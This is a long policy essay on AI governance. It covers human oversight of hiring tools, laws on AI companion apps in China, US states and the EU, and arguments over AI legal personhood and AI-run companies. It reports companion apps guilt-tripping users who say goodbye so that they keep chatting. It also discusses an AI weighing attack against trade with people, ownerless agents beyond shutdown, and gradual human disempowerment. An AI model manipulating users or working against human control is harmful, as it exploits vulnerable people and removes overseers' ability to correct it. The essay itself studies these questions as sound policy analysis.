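Regulators could start with the checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns Article 14 of the EU AI Act into questions such as whether more than one person oversees each case and how the interface reduces automation bias. However, a company could answer every question well even if its reviewers caught only one error in seven.

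The rate at which people overrule the system is also weak evidence. Some official guidance treats constant agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping, but a reviewer should rarely overrule a very accurate tool. Frequent overruling doesn't show good oversight either, since the American judges often overruled their tool and made poor decisions when they did.

Planting errors would be more informative. The supermarket could add a few known mistakes to the manager's queue each week, remove them before they affected anyone, and record how many she caught and how many correct recommendations she overruled. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) ranks such experiments among the more demanding tests, and they cost more than a form. Planted errors could also improve her work. Epping and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare cases when half of their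 practice items, rather than a fifth, were positive.

A high catch rate would show that she notices errors, but not that she has authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers two further conditions: the system's behaviour should respond to people's reasons, and it should be possible to identify a responsible person who understands the system and can influence it. Inspectors could check both by searching the supermarket's records for cases where the manager objected to a pattern in the rankings. They could see whether anyone changed the tool, whether her objection counted against her, and how long it took to switch the tool off. They could also ask the supermarket to hire without the tool for a week, because a manager cannot really stop a system that her employer cannot work without.

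## Whether governments should limit emotional attachment to AI

The human oversight that governments require for hiring tools is of little use for AI companions, because nobody supervises an adult's conversations with one and most adults would object if somebody did. Governments have instead made rules about what a companion may say, how long a child may talk to it and how easily a user can leave. These rules regulate relations between people and AI more directly than any others in force. China has national rules, a growing number of American states have their own, and the EU relies mostly on laws written for other purposes.

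### China's rules on human-like services

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. According to the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, they cover AI companions offered to the public in China through text, images, audio or video. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these also involve continuing emotional interaction. In *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Latham & Watkins considers the Measures unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

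The firmest rule bars providers from offering anyone under 18 a virtual partner, a virtual relative or any similar intimate relationship. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. If an app identifies a user as a minor, it must normally switch to a "minor mode", in which parents can receive safety alerts, block particular characters and limit spending.

Adults may have virtual partners, but a company may not aim for its service to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or make them dependent. It also may not indulge users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. After every two hours of continuous use, the app must remind the user to watch the time. If a user shows signs of dependence, it must also display a prominent notice that the conversation comes from an AI. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop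 promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there.

Users must register and give their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If someone is clearly at risk of suicide or faces a serious financial loss, the company must step in and notify that contact. The company must also assess the service's safety and report to the provincial cyberspace office before launch, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

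The same text imposes political duties like those for other Chinese chatbots, including a ban on promoting "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that it rejects. Companies also have to keep logs, which will eventually include political conversations if a user talks to a companion about everything.

The fines are low, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for violations that are serious or that a company refuses to correct, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health. An app with 100,000 users who each pay $5 a month would earn the maximum fine in two days. As with other rules issued by Chinese agencies, companies have more reason to fear suspension or removal from app stores. The stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment.

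### What changed after the draft

Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* includes a translation of the December 2025 draft, which differed from the final text in several ways:

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other services under 14 |
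| Older users | No simulated relatives | Guidance, warnings and help |
| A user who threatens suicide | A human operator takes over | The company intervenes and notifies the contact |
| Training models on conversations | Separate consent for all conversation data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| A child's chat history | Guardians can have it deleted | No such right for guardians |
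| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The final text is stricter than the draft about children's intimate relationships with AI and easier on companies in most other respects. A widow of 80 may now talk to a simulation of her dead husband, which the draft would have forbidden. The change respects her choice and suits a government that wants AI to keep its ageing population company.

Geopolitechs had objected that a parent could delete years of conversations that a 16-year-old relied on. The final text removes parents' power to do this, but a teenager whose companion was a virtual partner still loses the companion.

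Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), two Chinese legal scholars, criticise the Measures for identifying vulnerable people by a single standard and want the rules to consider mental condition too. A depressed 30-year-old man may well need more protection than a cheerful 70-year-old. But companies would have to find out who is depressed by analysing what people tell them in confidence. In Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University, who supports the Measures, calls the balance between protection and autonomy a key question for the future.

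### The American state laws

American legislators have concentrated on children. Five states passed chatbot laws in 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Chatbot Moment*, 2026), and legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 more bills in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026). By July 2026, twelve states had some form of chatbot safety law, including conservative Idaho and Nebraska and liberal Oregon and Washington. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) finds the laws more alike than different, which weakens the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state rules.

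California's 2025 law gives adults two protections. A company must disclose that its companion is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025).

A second law, signed on 10 September 2026, goes much further for children. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. It passed by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4, and OpenAI supported it. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day with a company's companions, and turns off notifications and most memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from:

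- expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child
- claiming to be conscious or to have emotions
- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
- praising a child out of proportion to the context
- asking for purchases to keep the relationship going

Prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation, and families can sue for actual harm. The independent audit requirement is weaker because companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032, probably including most that specialise in romantic companions. There may also be a gap in protection for known minors, because Adam's Law deletes the 2025 duties towards them, apparently from January, but most of its replacements start only on 1 July 2027.

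Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to tell all users, including adults, that they are not communicating with a human. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. A new law, effective 1 January 2027, bans a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18, including flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

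Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told reporters that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, if a girl shows a chatbot her poem and it calls the last line lovely, that might count as flattery. California's wording at least makes this depend on whether the praise is out of proportion.

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks, but Congress has not passed it. States are also using older laws. In October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults.

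### What the EU does with its existing laws

The EU has no law specifically on AI companions in force. The AI Act's transparency duty covers them, but its ban on harmful manipulation is hard to apply to emotional attachment. An authority would have to show that the system distorted someone's behaviour and that this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It is also unclear whether loneliness counts among the vulnerabilities that the Act forbids companies to exploit.

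Data protection law has had more effect so far. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million for using data without a proper legal basis and for lacking effective age checks. The GDPR also normally requires explicit consent before a company uses information about someone's health or sex life, which people often share with companion apps. But a company can meet all these requirements and still sell a product designed to make people dependent.

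In a nonbinding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent. The Commission has since proposed the KIDS Act, which is meant to protect minors and so would not change the rules for adults.

### Five hours a day

Suppose a divorced man of 45 talks to an AI companion he calls Clara every night from seven until midnight, or 35 hours a week. He has a job and pays his rent, but he has stopped seeing his two friends.

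| | Shanghai | Paris | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the evening | Reminders about the time at nine and eleven; a further notice if he seems dependent | A notice at the start that Clara is an AI | A notice only if a reasonable person could be misled |
| When he says goodnight | Clara must stop | No specific rule, unless the tactics amount to harmful manipulation | No specific rule |
| If he mentions suicide | The company must intervene and notify his emergency contact if his life is clearly at risk | No specific companion rule | The company must refer him to a crisis service |
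| His conversations | He can copy or delete them; training on sensitive parts needs separate consent | He can ask for a copy or deletion; use of sensitive parts normally needs explicit consent | General state privacy law |

None of the three places limits an adult's hours by law. In New York he would get one more notice at ten. California could unintentionally impose the strictest limit on him. From July 2027, a company that does not determine users' ages must apply the children's protections to everybody, so he could lose access to Clara after two hours until the company knows he is an adult. In most cases his phone or app store will supply an age bracket, so he won't have to upload a passport.

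The Chinese reminders are probably the least effective part of that system, since he already knows that Clara is an AI and that it is eleven o'clock. The rule about goodnight matters more. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and found that the apps answered roughly two in five with guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or similar tactics. In experiments, these tactics increased how much people engaged with the app after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity and anger, and did not enjoy the conversation more.

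### What trials and surveys have found

Companions can make people feel less lonely for a short time. In another set of experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than watching videos did. The longest of these experiments lasted a week.

Longer trials have found less benefit from talking to chatbots. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned about 300 first-semester students to text a supportive chatbot, text a randomly chosen fellow student or write a short journal entry every day for two weeks. Texting a fellow student reduced loneliness more than texting the chatbot, which did little better than writing in a journal. Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran trials with 3,532 people in which they varied how strongly a model behaved as if it sought a relationship with the user. Over a month, people came to enjoy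 the conversations less but still showed signs of wanting them, and their psychological and social health did not measurably improve.

The figures that cause the most alarm come from heavy users. Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI and found lower wellbeing among those who used it for companionship, especially if they used it intensively and had little human support.

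Neither result shows that heavy use makes people lonely. The divorced man might have been just as lonely without Clara, and his loneliness might be the reason he talks to her for so long. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text and to different topics, but let them decide how long to talk, so the comparison between heavy and light users has the same weakness as a survey. The participants also averaged only about five minutes a day. He talks for nearly sixty times as long, and no trial has tested use anywhere near that heavy.

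Dependence seems to affect a small share of AI's many users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 72% had tried an AI companion, and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships.

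Transcripts from the deaths that led to the American laws can show that a chatbot gave a suicidal teenager dangerous advice, which is reason enough to require a crisis procedure. But these deaths and the lawsuits over them cannot establish whether companions raise or lower the number of suicides overall. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, Maples and colleagues (2024) found that 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The students were volunteers and there was no comparison group, so the survey does not prove an overall benefit either.

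### Protection from dependence and the freedom to choose attachments

Supporters of limits can accept that adults may love whom or what they like and still object to the company's role. A company that sells subscriptions or advertising may earn more the longer a customer stays, so unlike a friend, it may have a financial reason to keep quiet when he stops going out. The customer also cannot tell which of his AI companion's habits came from tests of what keeps people talking. A gambler's consent does not justify a rigged machine, and the customer's consent to the relationship is likewise a poor defence of the design.

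Opponents of limits argue that people live alone with cats, write to prisoners they will never meet and spend their evenings in online games, and no official asks whether this replaces real social contact. Some companion users are housebound, grieving or awake at three in the morning, and would otherwise talk to nobody. Limits can hurt them directly. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users described feeling something like bereavement.

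Protecting users also reduces their privacy, because a company cannot detect dependence without monitoring their moods. An emergency contact is not always safe to call, either. A young man who has told only his AI companion that he is gay may not want the company to phone his father. China's Measures also show how easily one text can combine care for users' minds with control of their opinions. A democratic legislature would not copy the political clauses, but it would still be asking companies to judge which feelings are healthy.

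The case for limiting particular designs is much stronger than the case for limiting attachment itself. Users would lose nothing they value if governments banned companion apps from guilt-tripping people who say goodnight. Nor would they if companies had to give notice before shutting a companion down, as China already requires where notice is possible. Governments could also make apps enforce limits that users set for themselves, much as Britain lets people bar themselves from online betting sites. On Sunday morning, a user could set a two-hour limit that the app would have to enforce on Monday night. This would respect the user's choice better than either a legal cap or no limit at all.

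The balance is different for children, because governments already restrict what companies may sell them and what they may agree to. A ban on virtual partners for minors seems reasonable even if the evidence is weak, since a 15-year-old loses little by waiting. California's ban on encouraging emotional reliance is harder to judge, because a lonely child might need something to talk to. The law rightly lets an AI companion give information about abuse and neglect.

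### Data that could settle the question

A useful trial would last at least a year and recruit people who already use companions heavily. Researchers would vary the product rather than the hours of use, because they can hardly require someone to talk to a companion for five hours a day. One group would keep the ordinary app, and another would get a version without romantic language, appeals to guilt or unprompted messages. Researchers would mainly measure loneliness, hours spent with other people, and whether users who wanted to cut down managed to.

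To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, a tenth of a standard deviation, the trial would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people in each group. If a third dropped out, it would have to start with about 4,700 in total. That is still far too few to study suicide, because at the general American rate of about 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, researchers could expect fewer than one in the whole trial. For that, they would need to link health records with usage records from several companies, with users' consent or strong privacy protection.

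If people with the altered version saw more of their friends and were no lonelier, governments would have good grounds to restrict those features for adults too. If they became lonelier and saw nobody new, the restriction would only have deprived them of company. A mixed result is quite likely, with most users unaffected and a few much better or worse off. That would favour limits people set for themselves over a rule for everyone.

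China could produce some of this evidence soon. Its safety assessments already cover hours of use and users' ages, though the Measures do not require anyone to publish them. Its ban on virtual partners also ends at age 18, so researchers could compare people just below that age with people just above it. Many Chinese students take the university entrance exam and leave home at about the same age, which would change their social lives with or without AI. Researchers would therefore need the same comparison from before the ban began in July 2026.

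## Whether the law should rule out personhood for AI now

California and New York forbid AI companions to tell children that they have feelings, but their laws leave open whether an AI system could ever have any. At least four other American states have gone further and passed exclusion laws, which deny AI systems legal personhood, and some bills would also declare that AI is not conscious. Meanwhile, Delaware and Argentina have drafted laws that would let AI agents run companies.

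### What "personhood" can mean

People who debate AI personhood are often debating different questions. One is whether AI systems are conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be one. Another is whether they have moral status, meaning that people ought to consider their interests for their own sake. Many philosophers tie moral status to consciousness or the capacity to suffer, but Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) argue in *Alignment Is Not Enough* that it can rest on a system's relationships with people.

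The law has two reasons for treating something as a person. Human beings are persons because of what they are, and a legislature that thought AI systems deserved rights for their own sake could extend this "natural" personhood to them. Companies are persons because treating them as persons is useful to people. A supermarket chain can sign a lease and pay damages, so its creditors don't have to pursue every shareholder. Lawyers call this juristic personhood. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, trace it to Pope Innocent IV, who, in a commentary of 1250, gave monasteries certain rights as fictional persons but stressed that they had no souls.

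Legal personhood neither requires consciousness nor follows from it. A supermarket chain is a legal person although it feels nothing, while a pig is almost certainly conscious and has only the protection of cruelty laws. Proof that an AI system was conscious would therefore not show that it should own shares, and a law that let people sue an AI-run company would not imply that the AI had feelings. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) concludes that neither moral worth nor practical convenience yet justifies personhood for AI, but whether legislatures should rule it out in advance is a harder question.

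### The state exclusion laws

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills to ban AI personhood since 2022, and that four of those bills had become law by September.

| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Leaves AI out of the legal definition of a person |
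| Utah | 2024 | Stops government bodies from recognising AI, animals, plants, land, weather and other things as persons |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Bars legal personhood for AI |

Earlier in 2026, Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, in The Regulatory Review, still listed Tennessee's bill as pending. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March, but the September list of enacted laws did not include it. The bill's sponsor argued that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The idea is not confined to Republicans. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Democrat in Kentucky plans a similar bill, which would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

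Idaho ruled out personhood for AI before ChatGPT came out, when the public argument was mostly about rights for nature and animals, so AI was hardly the main target at first. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, asked legislators in Idaho and Utah for their reasons and found that they treated personhood as a matter of human genetics. That view cannot explain why companies are persons, so both states made an exception for them. The exception is awkward because corporate personhood is the only kind anyone is close to giving AI.

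AI systems had no legal rights in these states before the laws passed, so little changed immediately. Their main effect is on judges, who can develop the law through their rulings and might otherwise have recognised an AI system as a person.

### Ohio's House Bill 469

Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is much broader than the enacted laws. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under Ohio law, and would rule out both granting them personhood and considering them conscious. An AI system could not:

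- marry a person or another AI system
- serve as an officer, director or manager of a company
- own property, including bank accounts and intellectual property
- bear liability

The bill's liability rules would matter more in practice. The owner or user would be responsible for harm the system caused, even when somebody misused it. Developers could be liable for defects, and no company could avoid liability merely by calling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained". Owners would have to supervise systems that could affect people's welfare. Victims could pursue a parent company that had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages.

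The bill is loosely drafted. Its definition of "owner" includes anyone who creates an AI system, so a developer could face an owner's broad responsibility under one sentence and a developer's narrower liability under the next. Anything an AI system earns would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation", but a different company could be responsible for each. The bill also defines the term "emergent properties" but never uses it.

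Ohio could drop the declaration about sentience from its bill and hold companies just as responsible, because none of the liability rules depends on it. A California law that Kalantry cites does roughly this by barring defendants from arguing that their AI acted autonomously. The Ohio bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislature's two-year session ends in December.

### Europe's "electronic persons" and the position elsewhere

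In February 2017 the European Parliament considered the opposite course. Its resolution on robotics asked the Commission to study several ways of handling liability, including eventually creating a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These robots would then have to compensate for any damage they caused. Parliament worried that a victim might find nobody at fault if a robot had learned its behaviour after leaving the factory. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which would address much of this worry without creating a new kind of legal person.

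More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against legal personhood for AI in 2018, and the European Commission never proposed it. An expert group advised in 2019 that it was unnecessary, and the European Parliament itself took the same view in October 2020. The EU then put legal duties on companies through the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive. So a legislature can examine personhood for AI and drop it without passing a ban.

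The UK, China, Japan and South Korea have no general statute granting or forbidding AI personhood. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, discussed AI personhood as a radical possibility in July 2025 and made no recommendation. China's official ethics norms of 2021 make humans ultimately responsible for AI. Courts in Britain, Japan and South Korea have refused to accept an AI system as the inventor on a patent, but those rulings interpret patent law and do not decide whether AI can be a legal person.

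### Companies run by AI agents

An AI agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the staff at Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a draft law that would let such an agent be the legally recognised manager of a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). According to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), the company could sign contracts, own property and be sued. Other states would notice, because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware.

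The case for the plan is that agents already do business and the law should be able to identify them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a legal identity would make an agent's conduct traceable and give victims a definite party to sue for damages. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay runs an AI company, so neither is neutral. AllMind's summary of their article, which has the same title, lists safeguards. An AIC would have to hold capital, log its activity and tell the people it deals with that it is part of a test. The state could suspend or dissolve it, and the programme would end after 30 months.

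But the draft would also exempt many of the records from Delaware's freedom of information law, which is a poor choice for an experiment that others are meant to learn from. The bill has not reached the legislature. On 26 October James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Comer's party loses the House in January, so another chair will decide whether to pursue the matter.

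Argentina's government has sent its Congress a bill for "non-human corporations", which need not have any human shareholders. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that even the most autonomous version would need a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Experts called the plan a "laboratory of artificial impunity" in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). That seems exaggerated while the promoter has unlimited liability, but it will seem less so if the final law provides the "limited liability" for AI companies that President Javier Milei promised at the United Nations in September (El Mostrador, 2026).

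### The argument that any rights lead to more rights

Hoel and Aguirre oppose both kinds of personhood. They argue against natural personhood on the grounds that human-like rights belong to a conscious subject who lasts over time and can be happy or suffer. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious. Even if they were, it would be unclear which lasting individual held the rights, because many of these systems work as swarms.

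Their argument against juristic personhood does not depend on consciousness. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Rights free their holder from other people's control and give it power to act.
2. Companies have gathered many rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money on American elections.
3. An AI system that ran a company with no human in charge could use all of them.
4. Unlike a company, an AI system can plead its own case, win people's sympathy and copy itself, so it could press for more.
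5. Even limited rights are therefore likely to grow until they disempower people.

The first three steps seem right, and they give good reason to object to a company that no human controls. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, makes the same objection, imagining such companies lobbying politicians and suing people when "there is no human behind". The argument depends most on the fourth step, which has the least evidence. American companies have lobbied for centuries and still cannot vote or marry, so a limited set of rights can stay limited. But no company has ever been able to talk privately to a hundred million people every evening. Hoel (2026) notes in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that votes for AI would be absurd in any case, because AIs can be copied and their votes would soon outnumber human ones.

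Others doubt that giving AI systems rights would mean losing control of them. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, note that American law already lets officials restrict a human being's liberty to protect the public. They conclude that officials could suspend even an AI system with full natural personhood, provided that they stored its weights and state so that they could restart it. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Alexander and Simon do not want such rights for today's systems. Their argument answers the legal objection fairly well, but officials would have to suspend a system before its hearing, because few courts could hold one in the roughly 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra took to break into a hardened test network.

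### Companies too poor to pay

Legislators more often argue for exclusion on the simpler ground that a company should not be able to blame its software. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, likewise call robot rights a smoke screen and treat corporate rights as the closest comparison.

Suppose a business uses an AI agent that has a 2% chance each year of causing $5 million of harm, and a check costing $40,000 a year would prevent it. A company with $10 million in assets has an expected loss of 0.02 × $5 million = $100,000 a year without the check, so it pays for the check. If the owner moves the agent into a separate AI-run company with only $100,000 in assets, that company can lose at most $100,000. Its expected loss falls to 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to buy the check, and if the harm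 occurs, victims recover only 2% of their losses.

Owners can already do this with ordinary shell companies. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI would make it much worse, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among hundreds of them and defeat any capital requirement that applies to each separately. Many would also run on the same model, so a single defect could strike them all at once. If that happened to 1,000 companies like the one above in the same week, they would owe $5 billion and hold $100 million between them. An insurer that expected them to fail in different years could not pay either.

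Rules that require enough capital to survive 99.5% of years give a firm almost no reason to prevent a shared failure expected once in 500 years. Zucca would instead add up liability across all entities one owner controls, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require them to hold capital against that liability.

Ohio's bill deals with part of this, but a victim relying on its rule about underfunded subsidiaries would have to prove that the owner intended to evade damages. Kalantry adds that courts seldom hold owners liable for their company's debts, and that a victim would usually do better to sue the developer directly. All this is a strong argument against giving AI-run companies limited liability on easy terms, but not against every possible legal status, since Zucca thinks limited liability could work under strict enough conditions.

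### Rights as a reason to cooperate

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems should have some legal standing because this would protect people. They have in mind future systems that match human ability and pursue long-term plans, and they expect such systems to have goals that people do not share.

Without rights, such a system could not keep anything it earned or hold anyone to a promise, and its owners could switch it off or retrain it at any time. Each side would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, where it does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off in peace. Salib and Goldstein would change these incentives by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injury. Both sides could then gain from many small trades, and a side that attacked would lose the gains from future ones. They argue that a right not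 to be mistreated would achieve little on its own, because it creates nothing to trade.

Suppose, for illustration, that attacking people would bring an AI system a single gain of 60 and end all trade, while trade is worth 10 a year. Over ten years, trade is worth 100, so the system gains more from peace. If it later learns to manage without people and trade is worth only 3 a year, ten years of trade are worth 30, and it gains more from attacking. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that still need people and weakest for the most powerful ones, which people worry about most. Property would also give a hostile system money to prepare an attack. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that rights are not a panacea.

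The argument also assumes that AI systems would respond to legal incentives. AI Frontiers replies that companies respond to fines without being conscious, but admits that fines work on a company through the people who run it. Researchers could test this now by giving agents in a simulated market accounts that a mock court can fine, and comparing how often they break the rules with how often agents with nothing to lose do. Until there are such results, Salib and Goldstein's argument supports keeping AI personhood legally possible but gives little reason to grant it.

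### Whether a statute closes the question

Rost's argument for waiting begins with the science. No current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, but in a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within ten years. Legislation cannot change whether an AI is conscious. None of the exclusion laws or bills that Rost examined expires or provides for a scientific review, so none has a built-in way to correct a mistake.

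Legislators could fairly answer that they are setting a rule for courts, not making a claim about minds. The law treats companies as persons, and nobody concludes that companies have minds. This is a good defence of the Idaho law, which does not mention consciousness. It is a weaker defence of Ohio's bill, which would also forbid anyone to consider an AI system conscious, a provision that adds nothing useful to the ban on personhood.

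Rost also fears that research would suffer. In 1996, Congress restricted the use of federal money to promote gun control, and funding for research on gun violence then fell by 96%, even though the law did not ban such research. The comparison is rather weak, as Rost partly concedes, because the state bills do not restrict research funding.

A later legislature can repeal any of these laws by an ordinary vote, and Congress could override them, so Rost goes too far in writing that every such law closes the question permanently. The laws may also bind the courts less firmly than their sponsors hope, since the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, argues in a challenge to Utah's law that it interferes with judges' powers.

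The laws also leave a large gap, because they deny personhood to an AI system but not to a company that it manages. American states normally recognise each other's companies and let the home state decide who may manage them, so a Delaware AIC could probably trade in Idaho. For the same reason, Ohio might be unable to enforce its ban on AI managers against it. Exclusion laws therefore obstruct a judge who is persuaded that an AI system deserves rights, which is unlikely to happen soon, but do little about AI-run companies, which may exist in 2027.

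Politics is a bigger obstacle to repeal than law. After a vote of 94 to 2, few legislators would want to campaign for the rights of software. An expiry date would help because it would force a vote without anyone having to ask for one. Rost suggests ten years, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies reports that the science has materially changed. Britain's 2022 animal sentience law is a partial model, since it lists the animals it covers but lets ministers add further invertebrates.

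A narrower law would deal with most of the real dangers. Hoel and Aguirre recommend that a human control every AI system, that AI systems be registered, and that people be able to read the systems' decisions in court. A state could adopt these recommendations, bar AI from voting and from shielding its owners from liability, and limit the law to ten years, without taking a position on whether AI is conscious.

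### What should reopen it

Evidence of consciousness should reopen the question of moral status. An AI system's own claim to have feelings is poor evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing and its developer may have trained it on what to say about itself. Much stronger evidence would be agreement among otherwise conflicting theories of consciousness that a particular design is conscious. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward proposes agency, an understanding of other minds and self-awareness as necessary conditions for personhood, and finds the evidence on current language models inconclusive. If the evidence became strong, protection from cruelty would be the natural first step, as it was for animals, but it would not entail a right to own property or vote.

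In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel advises avoiding the problem by not creating systems that might or might not be persons. With such systems, people would have to risk either sacrificing human lives for something without interests or gravely wronging something whose interests matter. Hoel and Aguirre similarly want developers to choose "qualiaphobic" designs, which have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. But nobody can yet test for that capacity, so a company could not prove it had complied.

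Legislators should reopen the question of juristic personhood if, in a run of cases, courts agree that an AI agent caused harm but find no person or company they can hold responsible. One such case would not be enough. Legislators should still try stricter liability and compulsory insurance first, as the European Parliament might have done in 2017. Delaware's test could also provide evidence if the state published how much each AIC owed its victims and how much it paid.

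The question would become urgent if an AI agent had no owner. Such an agent might earn money online and pay for its own computing after the company that launched it had closed. Anyone it harmed would have no one to sue, and Ohio's bill would assign responsibility for the harm to an owner who no longer existed. The authorities might switch the agent off if they could find the servers. If they could not, a legislature would have to decide whether the agent's money could be used to compensate its victims, and who would handle the payments.

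## Who gains power over people through AI under each model

The debate about personhood concerns power that AI systems might one day hold in their own name, but people already use AI to gain power over other people. There is little agreement about whom to fear most. Some fear the few companies that build the leading models, because they could influence what billions of people read, buy and believe. Others fear the state, which has police and prisons and could use AI to watch everyone. Still others think ordinary people could lose their influence even if nobody tries to take it.

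A government cannot simply guard against all of these at once. If officials can inspect and shut down any model, companies have less power and the officials have more.

### How people could lose influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the reasons why states and markets have served people at all. Voting and consumer choice are part of the explanation, but institutions have also needed people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

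1. States and companies depend on people for work, taxes, military service and consent, so they have a practical reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human work, including the work of officials and soldiers.
3. Companies and governments that hold back fall behind their rivals, so most of them make the switch.
4. Institutions then lose less by ignoring people.
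5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. People with less income have less influence on politics, for example, and weaker politics gives them less protection at work.
6. Eventually people may be unable to reverse the process.

This can happen without anyone intending it and without the AI systems disobeying anyone. Each ministry that replaces its clerks with AI to save money is making a reasonable decision.

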